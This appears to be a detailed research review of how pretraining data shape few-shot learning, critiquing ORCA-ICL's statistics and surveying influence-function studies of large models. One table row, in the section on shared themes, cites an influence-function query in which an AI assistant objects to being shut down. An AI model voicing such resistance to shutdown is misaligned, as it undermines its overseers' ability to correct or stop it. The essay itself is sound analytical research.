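Han and colleagues tuned the number of rounds and reported the best result from one to five rounds. They matched the random data for size but did not select the best of several results for it. The pattern of repeated random baselines in their results implies that they chose the number of rounds separately for each combination of search task and test task.

Han and colleagues don't estimate how much this choice could have raised the scores, and no published critique seems to either, but a rough calculation is possible. If the selected data were no better than random data, and the five results varied independently by as much as the random results did, the best of the five would beat the random average by more than one standard deviation 58 per cent of the time. That would produce about 21 apparent gains in 36 combinations, and they found 20.

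The five results are not really independent, because each larger selection contains the smaller ones. Chance would therefore produce fewer gains than this, but more than the six or so expected from one result per combination. Either way, the number of gains is weak evidence that the search worked.

The size of some gains is much better evidence. On SST-2, AG News and SMS Spam, the selected data beat random data by about four standard deviations, a gap that choosing the best of five would almost never produce by chance. Five seeds give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, but that is unlikely to explain all three results. On Story Cloze the gap was 1.5 standard deviations, which the best of five would reach by chance nearly a third of the time. The same-task result therefore looks secure on three of these four tasks, though the gain on AG News was less than two points.

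Either choosing the number of rounds on a separate set of examples or reporting the results of all five rounds would have avoided the problem.

### The control without demonstrations

Knowledge of a task's subject can also lower the few-shot loss, so Han and colleagues tested the same models on prompts without demonstrations, where such knowledge should help too.

Han and colleagues found almost no improvement. Accuracy stayed at 46.8 per cent on SST-2 and fell from 44.4 to 43.8 per cent on SMS Spam. The biggest rise was one point, on Story Cloze, and accuracy on AG News fell by two points. They take this as confirmation that the selected data specifically support few-shot learning.

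But the original model already did badly on these prompts. All the tasks except AG News have two possible answers, and without demonstrations the model's accuracy on those was between 44 and 56 per cent, about what guessing would achieve on balanced data. A model at that level may be failing to identify the question or the labels to use, in which case better knowledge of film reviews would not raise its accuracy. The low starting point follows from the choice of tasks, since Han and colleagues kept only those on which demonstrations helped substantially.

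The control rules out the explanation that the selected sequences simply taught the model to do these tasks without demonstrations. The sequences could still have improved task knowledge that the model could use only after demonstrations showed it what to do.

### Label bias

Label bias is a language model's tendency to prefer one answer regardless of the input. Correcting it can greatly raise few-shot accuracy without making the model better at telling the inputs apart.

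Suppose a model classifies messages by adding two numbers, one for the evidence that the message is spam and one for the model's general bias toward the answer "spam". It answers "spam" when the total is above zero. The evidence is +1 for a typical spam message and −1 for a typical ordinary one. If the bias is +1.5, both totals are positive, so the model labels everything spam and scores 50 per cent on balanced data. If a little extra training lowers the bias to +0.5 and leaves the evidence values unchanged, the totals become +1.5 and −0.5, and the model labels both messages correctly.

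Correcting this bias can produce gains as large as the one on SMS Spam. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) reports that reordering the demonstrations in a sentiment prompt could move accuracy from 54 to 93 per cent, and that correcting the output probabilities for label bias raised accuracy by up to 30 points. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (Fei, Hou and colleagues, 2023) identifies a form of the bias that comes from a task's vocabulary. When the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J was given random words from a collection of tweets, some of them hateful, it gave the label "hate" a probability of 0.95. On datasets with a strong bias of this kind, GPT-J rarely did better than guessing, whichever demonstrations were used.

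The problem is also common in the task collection that Han and colleagues drew on. In *Beyond Performance*, Reif and Schwartz (2024) tested ten models on 279 tasks from that collection and measured unevenness as the standard deviation of accuracy across labels divided by overall accuracy. With eight demonstrations, this measure was still around 0.4. On a balanced task with two labels, that could mean 84 per cent accuracy on one label and 36 per cent on the other. Light fine-tuning on 16 labelled examples reduced the unevenness and raised accuracy considerably.

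None of these papers applies its findings to ORCA-ICL, so this objection is an inference. It fits SMS Spam best, where the original model scored only 45 per cent even with demonstrations. Accuracy on that task varied by more than four points between random selections, compared with less than two on most other tasks. Such large changes after training on arbitrary text suggest that many of the model's answers were close to switching labels.

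The objection is weaker for SST-2, where the original model already scored 75 per cent. Fei and colleagues gave GPT-J random words from SST-2 and found that the vocabulary did not strongly bias it toward either label. The search is also partly protected against label bias, because the guide examples are balanced and each round responds to any bias the previous one introduced.

Less label bias could be part of better few-shot learning, since the demonstrations partly serve to show the model that both labels occur. Measuring accuracy separately for each label, before and after training on the selected data, would help determine whether the 18-point gain reflects a change in label preference. If the original model called nearly every message spam and the trained model did not, much of the gain would come from that change. Correcting both models' output probabilities for label bias before comparing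 them would test this more directly.

### Shared ability or shared answer format

The transfer between tasks could mean that the search found text that supports a general ability to learn from demonstrations, but it could also come from other features the tasks share. In all of them, the model predicts a short label after a series of examples in a fixed layout, and the few-shot loss covers only the tokens of that label.

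Gradients of this kind are sensitive to the form of the answer. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rewrote the questions of five benchmarks in seven answer formats, including true or false, multiple choice and JSON, so that they could compare datasets that shared only a task or only a format. After a correction for noise, the cosine between gradients was near 0.4 for different benchmarks in the same format and near zero for the same benchmark in different formats. The pattern held in eight models from four families and at checkpoints from early pretraining onwards.

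Kim and colleagues also examined published selections from LESS, a method that chooses fine-tuning examples by the cosine similarity between their gradients and those of a target task. When the target was a multiple-choice test with lettered options, the share of examples with letter answers was 3.7 times as high in the selections as in the full pool.

Kim and colleagues compared question-and-answer examples with each other, while ORCA-ICL compares such examples with ordinary text. Their result therefore applies only to the guide gradient, one of the two gradients in Han and colleagues' cosine. If the guide gradient mostly reflects how to produce a short label, searches for different tasks would favor similar text, and gains would carry over between tasks even if the selected sequences did not improve learning from demonstrations in general. TweetQA is evidence against this explanation, because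 it also requires a short label but the gains from its selected sequences barely carried over to other tasks. A search guided by the same tasks in several answer formats could distinguish the two explanations.

### Cost and coverage

Finding the supportive data for one task took about a week on 32 Nvidia V100 GPUs. Han and colleagues compare the computation to training a language model on the same sequences one at a time. Each gradient has 6.7 billion components, so saving one for every group of four sequences would take roughly 8 petabytes at two bytes per component. Unless a method compresses the gradients, as TrackStar does, it has to recompute them whenever the guide changes.

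At the same rate, searching all of OPT's corpus would take about 36 weeks per task on those processors. Han and colleagues used as much of the corpus as their budget allowed, and the 97 per cent they left out could contain sequences with higher scores than any they found.

Han and colleagues also searched only with the finished model, and suggest repeating the search throughout pretraining to see how the supportive data change. The accuracy test started from the same model, so OPT had already learned to use demonstrations before they trained it again on at most 2,000 sequences, about 0.002 per cent of its corpus. The gains show that some of those sequences could improve the ability further, but not that OPT would have been worse without them.

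### Replications and successors

A non-exhaustive search of work from 2024 to 2026 found no replication of ORCA-ICL on OPT or any other model. Later papers cite its findings, though not always accurately. *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training* (2024) cites Han and colleagues as showing that bursty data improve few-shot learning, but Han and colleagues report that the selected sequences were less bursty overall, with their most frequent tokens making up less of the text.

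Two later projects have similar aims. *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, by Chen and colleagues, replaces the few-shot loss with a measure of induction heads. *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, by Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), still uses few-shot accuracy but looks for patterns within a text instead of ranking whole sequences.

They searched for pairs of phrases that follow a similar template, such as "mortality rates again in 2015" and "Infant mortality in 2013". To detect a pair, they trained GPT-2 for one small step on the earlier phrase and checked whether it then predicted the end of the later phrase better. This again tests whether learning one piece of text helps with another, but the search doesn't use a few-shot task.

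Chen, Zhao and colleagues then replaced the last token of the later phrase in each of the strongest pairs with a random one, and continued training GPT-2 models of four sizes on the altered text. Few-shot accuracy above chance fell by an average of 51 per cent relative to models that continued training on unaltered text. Replacing the same number of tokens at random places lowered it by only about 2 per cent.

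They also used a better control than accuracy without demonstrations: they fine-tuned the models on 128 examples of each task, which tests ability at the task without requiring the model to learn from its prompt. The largest model reached 62.4 per cent after training on text with damaged pairs and 62.1 per cent after training on text with random damage, and the differences for the smaller models were similarly small. Damaging the pairs had therefore hurt few-shot learning but left the models about as able to learn the tasks through fine-tuning. Fine-tuning Han and colleagues' models in the same way would show whether the selected sequences had improved their knowledge of the tasks, which low accuracy without demonstrations could have hidden.

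The 51 per cent drop may overstate how much of the models' few-shot ability originally came from these pairs. The GPT-2 models had already been trained, and Chen, Zhao and colleagues chose random replacement because it lets a model unlearn the patterns it knows. A model trained on such text learns that a repeated template often ends in nonsense, which prepares it less well for a few-shot prompt than never having seen the template.

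## What the selected documents looked like

Reading the selected sequences does little to explain why they would help. One sequence selected for SMS Spam contains an article about a Samsung virtual-reality headset. Han and colleagues print it beside a random sequence about arrests in refugee camps in Bangladesh, and neither is about spam. The headset article repeats some unusual tokens, including "VR", "Odyssey" and "AMOLED", and Han and colleagues suggest that a model could learn to copy from its context by predicting them. But they found such patterns too sparse and noisy to study by eye, so they compared selected and random sequences on three measures: similarity to the task's texts, the balance of frequent and rare tokens, and how much distant context helps a model predict the text.

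### Similarity to the task

If demonstrations work by helping a model locate a topic it already knows, the selected sequences should share the task's subject. Han and colleagues tested this with MAUVE, a measure of how alike two sets of texts are. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues designed the measure in *MAUVE* (2021) to compare machine-written text with human writing.

A language model first converts every text into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar lists. A clustering algorithm then sorts the texts from both sets into groups. The share of each set that falls into each group gives two histograms, P and Q, and MAUVE compares them with mixtures of the two:

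R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, for λ between 0 and 1.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(P‖R) = Σ P log(P/R), measures how far P is from a mixture R and is zero when the two are identical. Each λ gives a point with coordinates exp(−c·KL(Q‖R)) and exp(−c·KL(P‖R)), where c is a scaling constant. MAUVE is the area under the curve through these points. It is 1 for identical histograms and falls towards 0 as they diverge.

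For example, suppose the texts fall into two groups, film reviews and everything else. Reviews make up 80 per cent of the task's texts but 20 per cent of the training sequences. At λ = ½ the mixture is half reviews, and both divergences are 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.19. With c = 5, both coordinates are 0.38. They would be 1 if the histograms were identical and 0.03 if the histograms didn't overlap.

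Han and colleagues compared how similar the selected and random sequences were to each task's texts. They found no significant difference on five of the six tasks. On SST-2, the film-review task, the selected sequences were less similar than the random ones. They infer that the improvement may be a "meta ability", which text unrelated to the task can strengthen.

The five null results are weak evidence that subject matter plays no part. Han and colleagues report only the difference between two MAUVE scores. Both scores could be close to zero, since one set contains tweets or single reviews and the other contains 2,048-token stretches of web text. If so, a modest difference in topic would barely change the scores. Scoring sequences in groups of four would also dilute any real difference, and a fully trained model may have little left to learn from text on a familiar subject.

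#### Models trained on a single kind of text

Shin, Lee and colleagues (2022) provide better evidence in *On the Effect of Pretraining Corpora on In-context Learning*. They trained separate 1.3-billion-parameter models on different parts of the corpus for HyperCLOVA, a Korean counterpart of GPT-3. In one test, the models had to identify the topic of a news headline, with either 70 demonstrations or none. The results below are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100. Always choosing the most common topic would score 8.3.

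| Training text | 70 demonstrations | No demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| News | 14.4 | 48.0 |
| Blogs | 60.7 | 49.3 |
| Question-and-answer site and encyclopedia | 42.8 | 37.7 |
| The same two sources plus news | 27.5 | 51.9 |
| Full corpus | 59.6 | 42.8 |

The news model classified headlines well without demonstrations but not with them. Adding news to the other two sources likewise raised the score without demonstrations and lowered it with them. A model can therefore know a subject without being able to learn from demonstrations about it.

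The lower score could come from having less of the other two sources, rather than from any harm done by news articles. Shin and colleagues trained every model on about 150 billion tokens, repeating text where necessary. News made up 72 per cent of the three-source mixture, so the model trained on it got far less text from the question-and-answer site and the encyclopedia than it would have without the news.

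Shin and colleagues also found a case where relevant text did help. About 2.5 per cent of the question-and-answer site's text includes Korean questions about English, often with a sentence in both languages. The model trained only on that site did badly on most few-shot tasks, but it was the best of the seven single-source models at translating from Korean to English, and slightly better than the model trained on the full corpus. This text resembled the task in form as well as subject, because it put Korean sentences beside their English equivalents, as a translation prompt does.

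### Rare tokens

In most texts, a few words such as "the" occur many times and a large number occur only once. Zipf's law describes this pattern. If the tokens are ranked from most to least frequent, the frequency f of the token at rank r is roughly proportional to 1/r^α, so that

log f ≈ constant − α log r.

The exponent α, Zipf's coefficient, measures how steeply frequency falls with rank. Han and colleagues estimated it for each 2,048-token sequence by fitting a straight line to log frequency against log rank and reversing the sign of the slope.

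Three 11-word texts show how the coefficient behaves:

| Text | Zipf's coefficient |
|---|---|
| A: three words, used 6, 3 and 2 times | 1.00 |
| B: one word used 6 times, five words used once | 0.89 |
| C: two words, used 6 and 5 times | 0.26 |

B has a lower coefficient than A, and nearly half of it consists of words that appear only once. Han and colleagues found that the selected sequences had a significantly lower average coefficient than random ones on all six tasks. They conclude that the selected sequences contain more rare tokens, as B does, and are probably harder to predict.

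But text C has the lowest coefficient of the three, even with no rare words. A real sequence contains far more distinct tokens, but repetition can still move the coefficient in either direction. The ranking also covers only one sequence at a time, so an everyday word that appears once counts as rare, while "AMOLED" counts as frequent if the article uses it ten times.

#### Rare classes and bursts of repetition

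Han and colleagues chose this measure because of an experiment with images in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022). Chan and colleagues trained small networks of the kind used in language models on sequences of eight handwritten characters, each followed by its label. The network had to label a ninth character. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could either memorise the labels or look for a matching example in the sequence.

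To find out which it had learned, Chan and colleagues showed it two characters that it had never seen, with four examples of each, and randomly gave one the label 0 and the other the label 1. Memory is no help on this test. Two properties of the training data improved the results:

- **Burstiness.** In a bursty sequence, the character to be labelled had already appeared three times. A larger share of such sequences led to more learning from context.
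- **Many rare classes.** Learning from context improved as the number of different characters rose from 100 to 1,600 and then to 12,800, which made each character rarer.

The networks needed both properties. Rare characters are hard to memorise, and bursts of repetition make it worthwhile to look back through the sequence.

The finding about selected text fits the result on rare classes, if the lower coefficient reflects more rare tokens. It is unclear whether it also fits the result on burstiness. Han and colleagues call the selected sequences less bursty because they equate burstiness with a skewed frequency distribution. Chan and colleagues varied the two separately, and found that a very skewed distribution of characters reduced learning from context while burstiness increased it. Zipf's coefficient doesn't measure whether a token that is rare in the corpus occurs several times in one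 sequence, as "AMOLED" does in the headset article. Comparing each token's repeats within a sequence to its frequency in the whole corpus would test the fit more directly, and would also show whether the selected sequences resemble the repetitive documents that Chen, Luo and Pan found in the training data of Pythia, a family of openly released models.

Later work gives the coefficient the opposite meaning. In *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training*, Zhao, Qu and colleagues take a lower coefficient as a sign of more burstiness. They trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on the same documents, joined into 2,048-token sequences in different ways:

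| How documents share a sequence | Zipf's coefficient | Few-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Joined at random | 2.122 | 63.5% |
| Joined with others from the same source | 2.119 | 65.0% |
| Joined with similar documents | 2.107 | 70.9% |
| Model cannot look back past the start of a document | 2.119 | 70.5% |

Sequences of similar documents contained slightly more repeated phrases than sequences of random ones but had a lower coefficient. Two of the models had the same coefficient but differed by 5.5 points in few-shot accuracy, so the coefficient doesn't determine accuracy. Zhao, Qu and colleagues suggest that joining similar documents helps because it exposes the model to less distracting text.

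### How much distant context helps

Few-shot prompts place useful information some distance before the answer. Han and colleagues therefore measured how much easier the selected text becomes to predict when a model can see further back. For a single token, the information gain is the drop in loss when a longer context replaces a shorter one:

gain = −log p(token | short context) + log p(token | long context).

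If the longer context raises a token's probability from 0.10 to 0.20, the gain is ln(0.20/0.10) = 0.69 nats. A rise from 0.10 to 0.12 is a gain of 0.18 nats. If the longer context lowers the probability, the gain is negative.

Han and colleagues extended the average context from 128 tokens to 256, 512 or 1,024. To save computation, they cut each sequence into blocks and let the model see only the earlier tokens in the same block, so blocks of 256 tokens give an average context of about 128. They measured the loss with a smaller OPT model (1.3 billion parameters) than the one they had searched with, so that the gain would reflect the text rather than the search model. An even smaller OPT model showed a similar trend.

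For all six tasks, the selected sequences gained less from distant context than random sequences did, and the gap widened as the context grew longer. This is surprising, because one might expect a model to learn to use context from text where context is especially useful.

Han and colleagues propose that the selected sequences contain confounding spans, which are stretches of earlier text that look relevant but lead to the wrong continuation. For example, an article comparing two headsets might give a price for each. When the article later returns to one headset's price, the model has to select the right figure from the two. A few-shot prompt poses a similar problem because its demonstrations have several different labels, and the model has to identify which are relevant to the new input. On this account, training on difficult text improves a model's ability to separate relevant from irrelevant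 context.

A result from Chan and colleagues makes this more plausible. When they replaced identical copies of each character with drawings by 20 different people, the networks learned more from context, even though the task was harder. The variation hindered memorisation more than matching, so difficulty can favour learning from context. But different drawings of one character are not misleading in the way a confounding span is.

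### Other explanations for the low gain

#### Irrelevant context

Distant context may fail to help because it is irrelevant. When a training sequence joins several documents, an article about football will rarely help a model predict the recipe that follows it. Han and colleagues acknowledge that such context can be difficult "in a useless way".

Training on irrelevant context doesn't seem to teach models to ignore it. Zhao, Qu and colleagues gave their models two unrelated documents in a row and measured how much attention still went to the first while the models processed the second. About 250 tokens into the second document, models trained on randomly joined documents still gave the first about half of their attention, averaged over layers. Models trained on similar documents gave it less. Training on randomly joined documents also led to the worst few-shot accuracy. These results count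 against the idea that any hard-to-use context helps, but not against the narrower claim about confounding spans within a document.

The average gain cannot distinguish irrelevant text from confounding spans. If context raises one token's probability from 0.10 to 0.20 and lowers another's from 0.20 to 0.10, the average gain is zero, the same as when context affects neither. Irrelevant text should produce many gains close to zero, while confounding spans should produce a wider spread, with some gains clearly negative. Publishing the gain for each token would therefore allow an easy first test.

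#### Text that is difficult or easy throughout

Serial numbers, lists of names and garbled pages are hard to predict no matter how much context the model has. Such text would have a low gain and many tokens that occur only once, so it could also explain the result on Zipf's coefficient.

Very easy text also has a low gain, because a token that already has a probability of 0.80 can gain at most 0.22 nats. Comparing the short-context loss of the selected and random sequences would show whether the selected text is hard, easy or neither.

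#### A side effect of cosine similarity

The search ranked sequences by the cosine between their gradients and the few-shot gradient. This cosine depends partly on components of the gradient unrelated to the task. Suppose two sequences have gradients with a component of 1 along the few-shot gradient, but components of 2 and 4 at right angles to it. A plain gradient step on either sequence would lower the few-shot loss by about the same amount, but their cosines are 0.45 and 0.24, so the sequence with the smaller component at right angles ranks much higher.

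Some kinds of text may consistently have small components in other directions. Such text would rank highly for many different queries, so the selected sequences would share traits that have nothing to do with demonstrations. Comparing the selected sequences with random ones cannot rule this out, because the random ones were not chosen by cosine similarity.

The lower coefficient and the lower gain appeared on all six tasks, including Sentiment 140 and TweetQA, where the selected data did not clearly improve on random data. So the two traits are not enough to make a sequence helpful, and they may come from the selection method. Repeating the search with prompts without demonstrations, or with ordinary text as the query, would show whether the same traits still appear.

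#### A training experiment

Han and colleagues describe their analyses as mainly correlational and suggest building training data with these traits to find out whether they matter. A useful version would start with ordinary sequences that have similar losses with a short context and contain similar numbers of documents. The experimenters would then make four sets from them:

1. Sequences left as they are.
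2. Sequences with unrelated text in place of the distant context.
3. Sequences with a misleading passage added to the distant context, while the relevant passage stays in place.
4. Sequences with random tokens scattered throughout, which makes them harder to predict at any context length.

Training copies of one model on each set and comparing few-shot accuracy would separate the explanations. If the benefit comes from confounding spans, the third set should do best. If difficulty of any kind is enough, the fourth should also beat the first. If none of the altered sets beats the first, the low gain is more likely to be a by-product of the search.

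### Training data built since

No published work appears to have built a training set from text with a low information gain or a low Zipf's coefficient to improve few-shot learning. In the closest experiment, which concerns a different trait, Chen, Zhao and colleagues found that damaging pairs of phrases with similar templates reduced few-shot accuracy more than damaging exact repetitions or other long-range dependencies did. The two phrases in a pair were 343 tokens apart on average. Seeing the earlier phrase should usually make the later one easier to predict, so text rich in such pairs would probably have a higher gain from distant context, other things being equal.

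Developers of long-document models have also mostly looked for helpful context. *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes a filter that compares a text's predictability with and without earlier passages and removes samples with distracting context. *EntropyLong* (2025) reports constructing sequences in which distant links gave an average gain of 0.68 nats each.

Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Which Long Documents Matter?*, tested this kind of selection under controlled conditions. They continued training Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 6 billion tokens of documents at least 128,000 tokens long. They trained one version on random documents and another only on documents in which more than 5 per cent of the scored tokens became much easier to predict with a long context.

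Over three training runs, the selected documents raised the average score on a set of long-context tests from 51.1 to 55.6. Most of the improvement was in finding information in a long text. In the one run that Jia and colleagues broke down by type of test, recall at 128,000 tokens rose by about 21 points and few-shot learning by about 2. Choosing documents by their perplexity (a measure of how hard they are to predict overall) did not beat random choice. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a similar filter based on distant context, but its developers instead filtered documents by how well they compress. Jia and colleagues note that the developers had found no clear advantage in the context-based filter.

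These results make it unlikely that a low gain is desirable in general, but they don't refute Han and colleagues. The documents were more than 60 times as long as theirs, and a document can have a low average gain if context makes many of its tokens easier to predict but others harder.

Training only on helpful context may also make models less robust. In the fine-tuning experiments of *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026), models trained with relevant context were more accurate when the context was informative, but less robust when it was absent or misleading. Some training on misleading context might therefore still be useful, as we would expect from Han and colleagues' explanation.

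## What influence functions return for large models

The sequences that Han and colleagues found for few-shot learning looked unrelated to the tasks. Two surveys by Grosse and colleagues and by Ruis and colleagues applied influence functions to larger models and found sequences that are much easier to interpret. Both groups looked for training sequences that made a particular completion more probable, rather than ones that improved few-shot accuracy. The prompts they discuss in detail also contain no demonstrations, so their results bear on few-shot ability only indirectly.

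### Searching at least ten million sequences

Grosse and colleagues studied models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. Each query was a prompt with a completion, such as "The first President of the United States was" followed by "George Washington". They used EK-FAC to estimate how much each 512-token training sequence raised log p(completion | prompt).

For some queries, they used a version of BM25, a standard text-search formula based on shared words, to pick the 10,000 sequences closest to the query. They did most of their analysis on unfiltered sequences, however, to avoid missing influential ones that don't share the query's words. They estimated that 5 million unfiltered sequences would usually contain as many highly influential ones as the filtered set, and they scanned at least 10 million, or about 5 billion tokens.

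The top sequences clearly shared words with the query when scored with EK-FAC, but had no noticeable relationship to it when scored with a plain gradient dot product. Han and colleagues also compared gradients without correcting for curvature, although they used cosine similarity. Their sequences may therefore look odd partly because of the method rather than because of few-shot learning.

In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1 per cent of sequences accounted for between 12 and 52 per cent of the total positive influence, depending on the query. For most queries the highest scores followed a power law, so the number of sequences scoring above a threshold fell by a fixed factor each time the threshold doubled.

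Even so, no single sequence had much influence. A score of 1 means that adding one copy of the sequence to the training data would raise the completion's log-probability by 1 nat. A score of 0.1 would make the completion about 11 per cent more probable. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and none of the eight queries that Grosse and colleagues plotted had a sequence above 1. Grosse and colleagues conclude that the model learned the completions from many examples together, since the completions carry far more than 1 nat of information. For all six famous quotations they tried, however, the top sequences contained the quotation itself, so the search can find a direct source when there is one.

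### From shared words to shared themes

As the models grew, the top sequences had less wording and more meaning in common with the query.

| Completion | Top sequences, 810 million parameters | Top sequences, 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| An AI assistant objects to being shut down | Unrelated texts with words such as "continue" and "existing" | Stories about survival, including one in which a computer asks its crew to stay |
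| Solution to a word problem about selling clips | A legal text about clips on a lift cable | Solutions to other mathematical problems |
| Binary search code with uninformative variable names | Text that repeats A, B and C | Working code, including a binary search in Java |
| A spoof account of Justin Bieber as Canada's prime minister | Pages that mention "Nickelback" or "ball-in-a-cup" | Political satire and parodies |

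Simple facts were an exception, because even the smallest model's top sequences often contained the information needed. Grosse and colleagues also translated two queries into Korean and Turkish. The English sequences that had most influenced the original queries had almost no influence on the translations in the smallest model, but their influence grew with model size.

These examples are somewhat tidier than the raw rankings. Grosse and colleagues usually skipped sequences whose influence came from only a handful of tokens, because these often seemed irrelevant. They don't know whether those scores were errors or real effects. They also chose some examples because they were interesting, such as the Java code, which ranked third. Crowdworkers who read the top sequences for seven queries found most of them relevant. But people can find a link between almost any two texts, and mixing in random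 sequences would have shown how often the crowdworkers did this.

### Word order

Grosse and colleagues studied what makes a sequence influential by writing sentences about invented things and scoring them as if they were training data. One query was "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was", completed by "Zorald Pfaff". Reworded versions of this fact still scored high as long as the name came after the description. When the name came first, the score dropped sharply, and deleting the description made no further difference, so the remaining influence came from the name alone.

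Translation showed the same effect. For a query that translates English into Mandarin, most of the top 100 sequences put the English first. Grosse and colleagues report that reversing the order cut the influence by at least a factor of ten, although the influence in their printed example fell only from 0.116 to 0.030. The Mandarin text alone scored 0.020.

"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" suggests that a model represents what it has already read mainly in its lower layers and forms detailed predictions in its upper layers, so stating a fact in one order trains a different part of the network than stating it in reverse. The paper cautions that influence scores describe small changes around the final parameters, and that a full training run might still teach the model both orders.

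If the effect extends to few-shot prompts, a page that gives a headline and then its topic should help with the headline task much more than a page that gives the topic first. Two documents on the same subject could then differ greatly in influence because of the order in which they present information. This is an extrapolation, since the test sentences contained no demonstrations.

### Factual questions and reasoning questions

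*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes et al., 2024) uses EK-FAC to compare how models recall facts with how they reason. It studies two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, pretrained on the same data.

Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 reasoning questions. Half of the reasoning questions asked for the slope of a line through two points. The other half were two-step arithmetic problems such as (7 − 4) × 7 for the smaller model and linear equations for the larger one. The reasoning prompts told the model to think step by step, and the score covered the whole written solution.

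Ruis and colleagues drew six sequences from every pretraining batch, which gave them 5 million "documents" of 512 tokens each. To compare completions of different lengths, they divided each score by the completion's information content:

influence per nat = influence / (−log p(completion | prompt)).

By this measure, individual documents usually mattered less for reasoning than for facts, and the total influence varied less from question to question. Ruis and colleagues take this as a sign that the models reason from a broader set of documents. But in the larger model, the top-ranked documents held a slightly larger share of the positive influence for reasoning than for facts. This difference may be noise.

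#### How often the answer appeared

If a model solves a problem by recalling its solution, documents containing that solution should rank near the top. For each question, Ruis and colleagues searched the top 500 documents for it, partly by hand and partly with a larger language model, and checked what the model found.

| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Answers found for reasoning questions |
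|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 2 |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0 |

Even the two reasoning answers were spread over separate documents. For example, one might contain 7 − 4 = 3 and another 3 × 7 = 21.

This contrast is meaningful only if the sample contained answers that could have ranked highly. In a random part of the sample, Ruis and colleagues found individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions in documents outside the top 500, but a full answer for only one. For the slopes and linear equations together, they found three steps. The claim that answers apparently had little influence on the models is therefore reasonably well supported for arithmetic but barely tested for the other two types.

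#### Procedural documents

The highly ranked documents were often procedural, meaning that they showed how to reach a solution rather than giving the solution to the question itself. One was a JavaScript function that computes (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁), and another was a multiple-choice question about the slope formula.

Documents that explain how to calculate a slope appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. They filled 38 of the 2,000 top places (20 questions with 100 documents each) in the smaller model and 51 in the larger. Chance would produce these numbers only if about one page in 50 in the corpus explained slopes, so the ranking clearly favours such pages, though they filled less than 3 per cent of the top places. A language model was used to label the top 500 documents for each question, and it labelled many as containing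 similar arithmetic or algebra on other numbers.

Code was also over-represented among the top documents. Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites popular with programmers, supplied about ten times as many as its share of the corpus would predict, and other code sources supplied about twice as many. However, the same sources were also over-represented at the bottom of the ranking, among documents that made the solutions less probable. Code evidently has large effects on these solutions, but the ranking doesn't show that its overall effect is positive.

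The lists of top documents also use a different score from the results on influence per nat. Before reading the documents, Ruis and colleagues divided each score by the length of the document's gradient to reduce noise. This can change the order of the documents, as cosine similarity does.

#### Agreement between questions

For every pair of questions, Ruis and colleagues calculated the correlation between the two questions' influence scores across all 5 million documents. The scores tended to correlate when both questions required the same type of reasoning, most strongly for slope questions in the larger model. In three of the four combinations of model and reasoning type, a document's influence on one question strongly predicted its influence on another of the same type. Most pairs of factual questions showed no such correlation, and neither did most pairs of questions that required different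 types of reasoning.

The size of the correlations matters much more than their reported significance levels. All of the positive correlations had p-values below 4 × 10⁻⁸, but with 5 million documents a correlation of only 0.0025 would pass that threshold.

Documents could also have similar scores because solutions of the same type look alike. To check, Ruis and colleagues wrote control questions that resemble the reasoning questions but require no reasoning, such as "The slope of the line is -22. What is the slope of the line?" These mostly showed no correlation, so similar wording in the questions isn't enough. But the score is computed on the answer, and the controls' answers lack the numbered steps of a real solution. Ruis and colleagues think the format of the steps explains some of the correlation and the procedure explains most of it. Kim and colleagues found that answer format dominated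 gradients in their experiments, so a useful test would compare different procedures written out in the same format.

### Changing the data and training again

Neither survey retrained a large model without its top-ranked pretraining documents. Ruis and colleagues instead tested their influence scores on fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 reading-comprehension examples, then repeated the fine-tuning from the start without the 2,000 most influential examples. Average accuracy over five runs was 38 per cent, compared with 57 per cent after removing random examples and 43 per cent after removing those with the highest gradient dot products.

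This shows that the score can identify examples that matter for accuracy, even though it estimates an effect on probability. But the experiment removed a quarter of a small dataset, while a pretraining corpus may contain thousands of interchangeable pages on slopes. Controlled tests, such as those by Sindlinger and colleagues, examine more directly when influence scores are reliable.

Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025) also studied fine-tuning in *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* They scored examples by their influence on the average log-likelihood of 100 correct answers. Difficult mathematics problems had the most influence on mathematical reasoning and also helped with code, while easy programming tasks helped most with code. Kou and colleagues then replaced easy mathematics problems with hard ones and hard programming tasks with easy ones, keeping the total at 17,000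 examples, and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the new mix. They also tried the reverse.

| Fine-tuning data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original mixture | 10.0% | 6.7% | 77.2% | 33.8% |
| Harder mathematics, easier code | **20.0%** | **16.7%** | **78.2%** | **35.3%** |
| Easier mathematics, harder code | 13.0% | 10.0% | 76.4% | 30.0% |

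The AIME is a school mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, so the rise from 10 to 20 per cent is only three more correct answers. The reverse mixture also beat the original on both AIME sets, which the influence scores would not predict. The results on LiveCodeBench, a set of 400 programming problems, fit the scores better, though the gain from the recommended mixture was only about six problems. The experiment tests broad categories of data, so it provides little evidence about whether the scores rank individual examples correctly.

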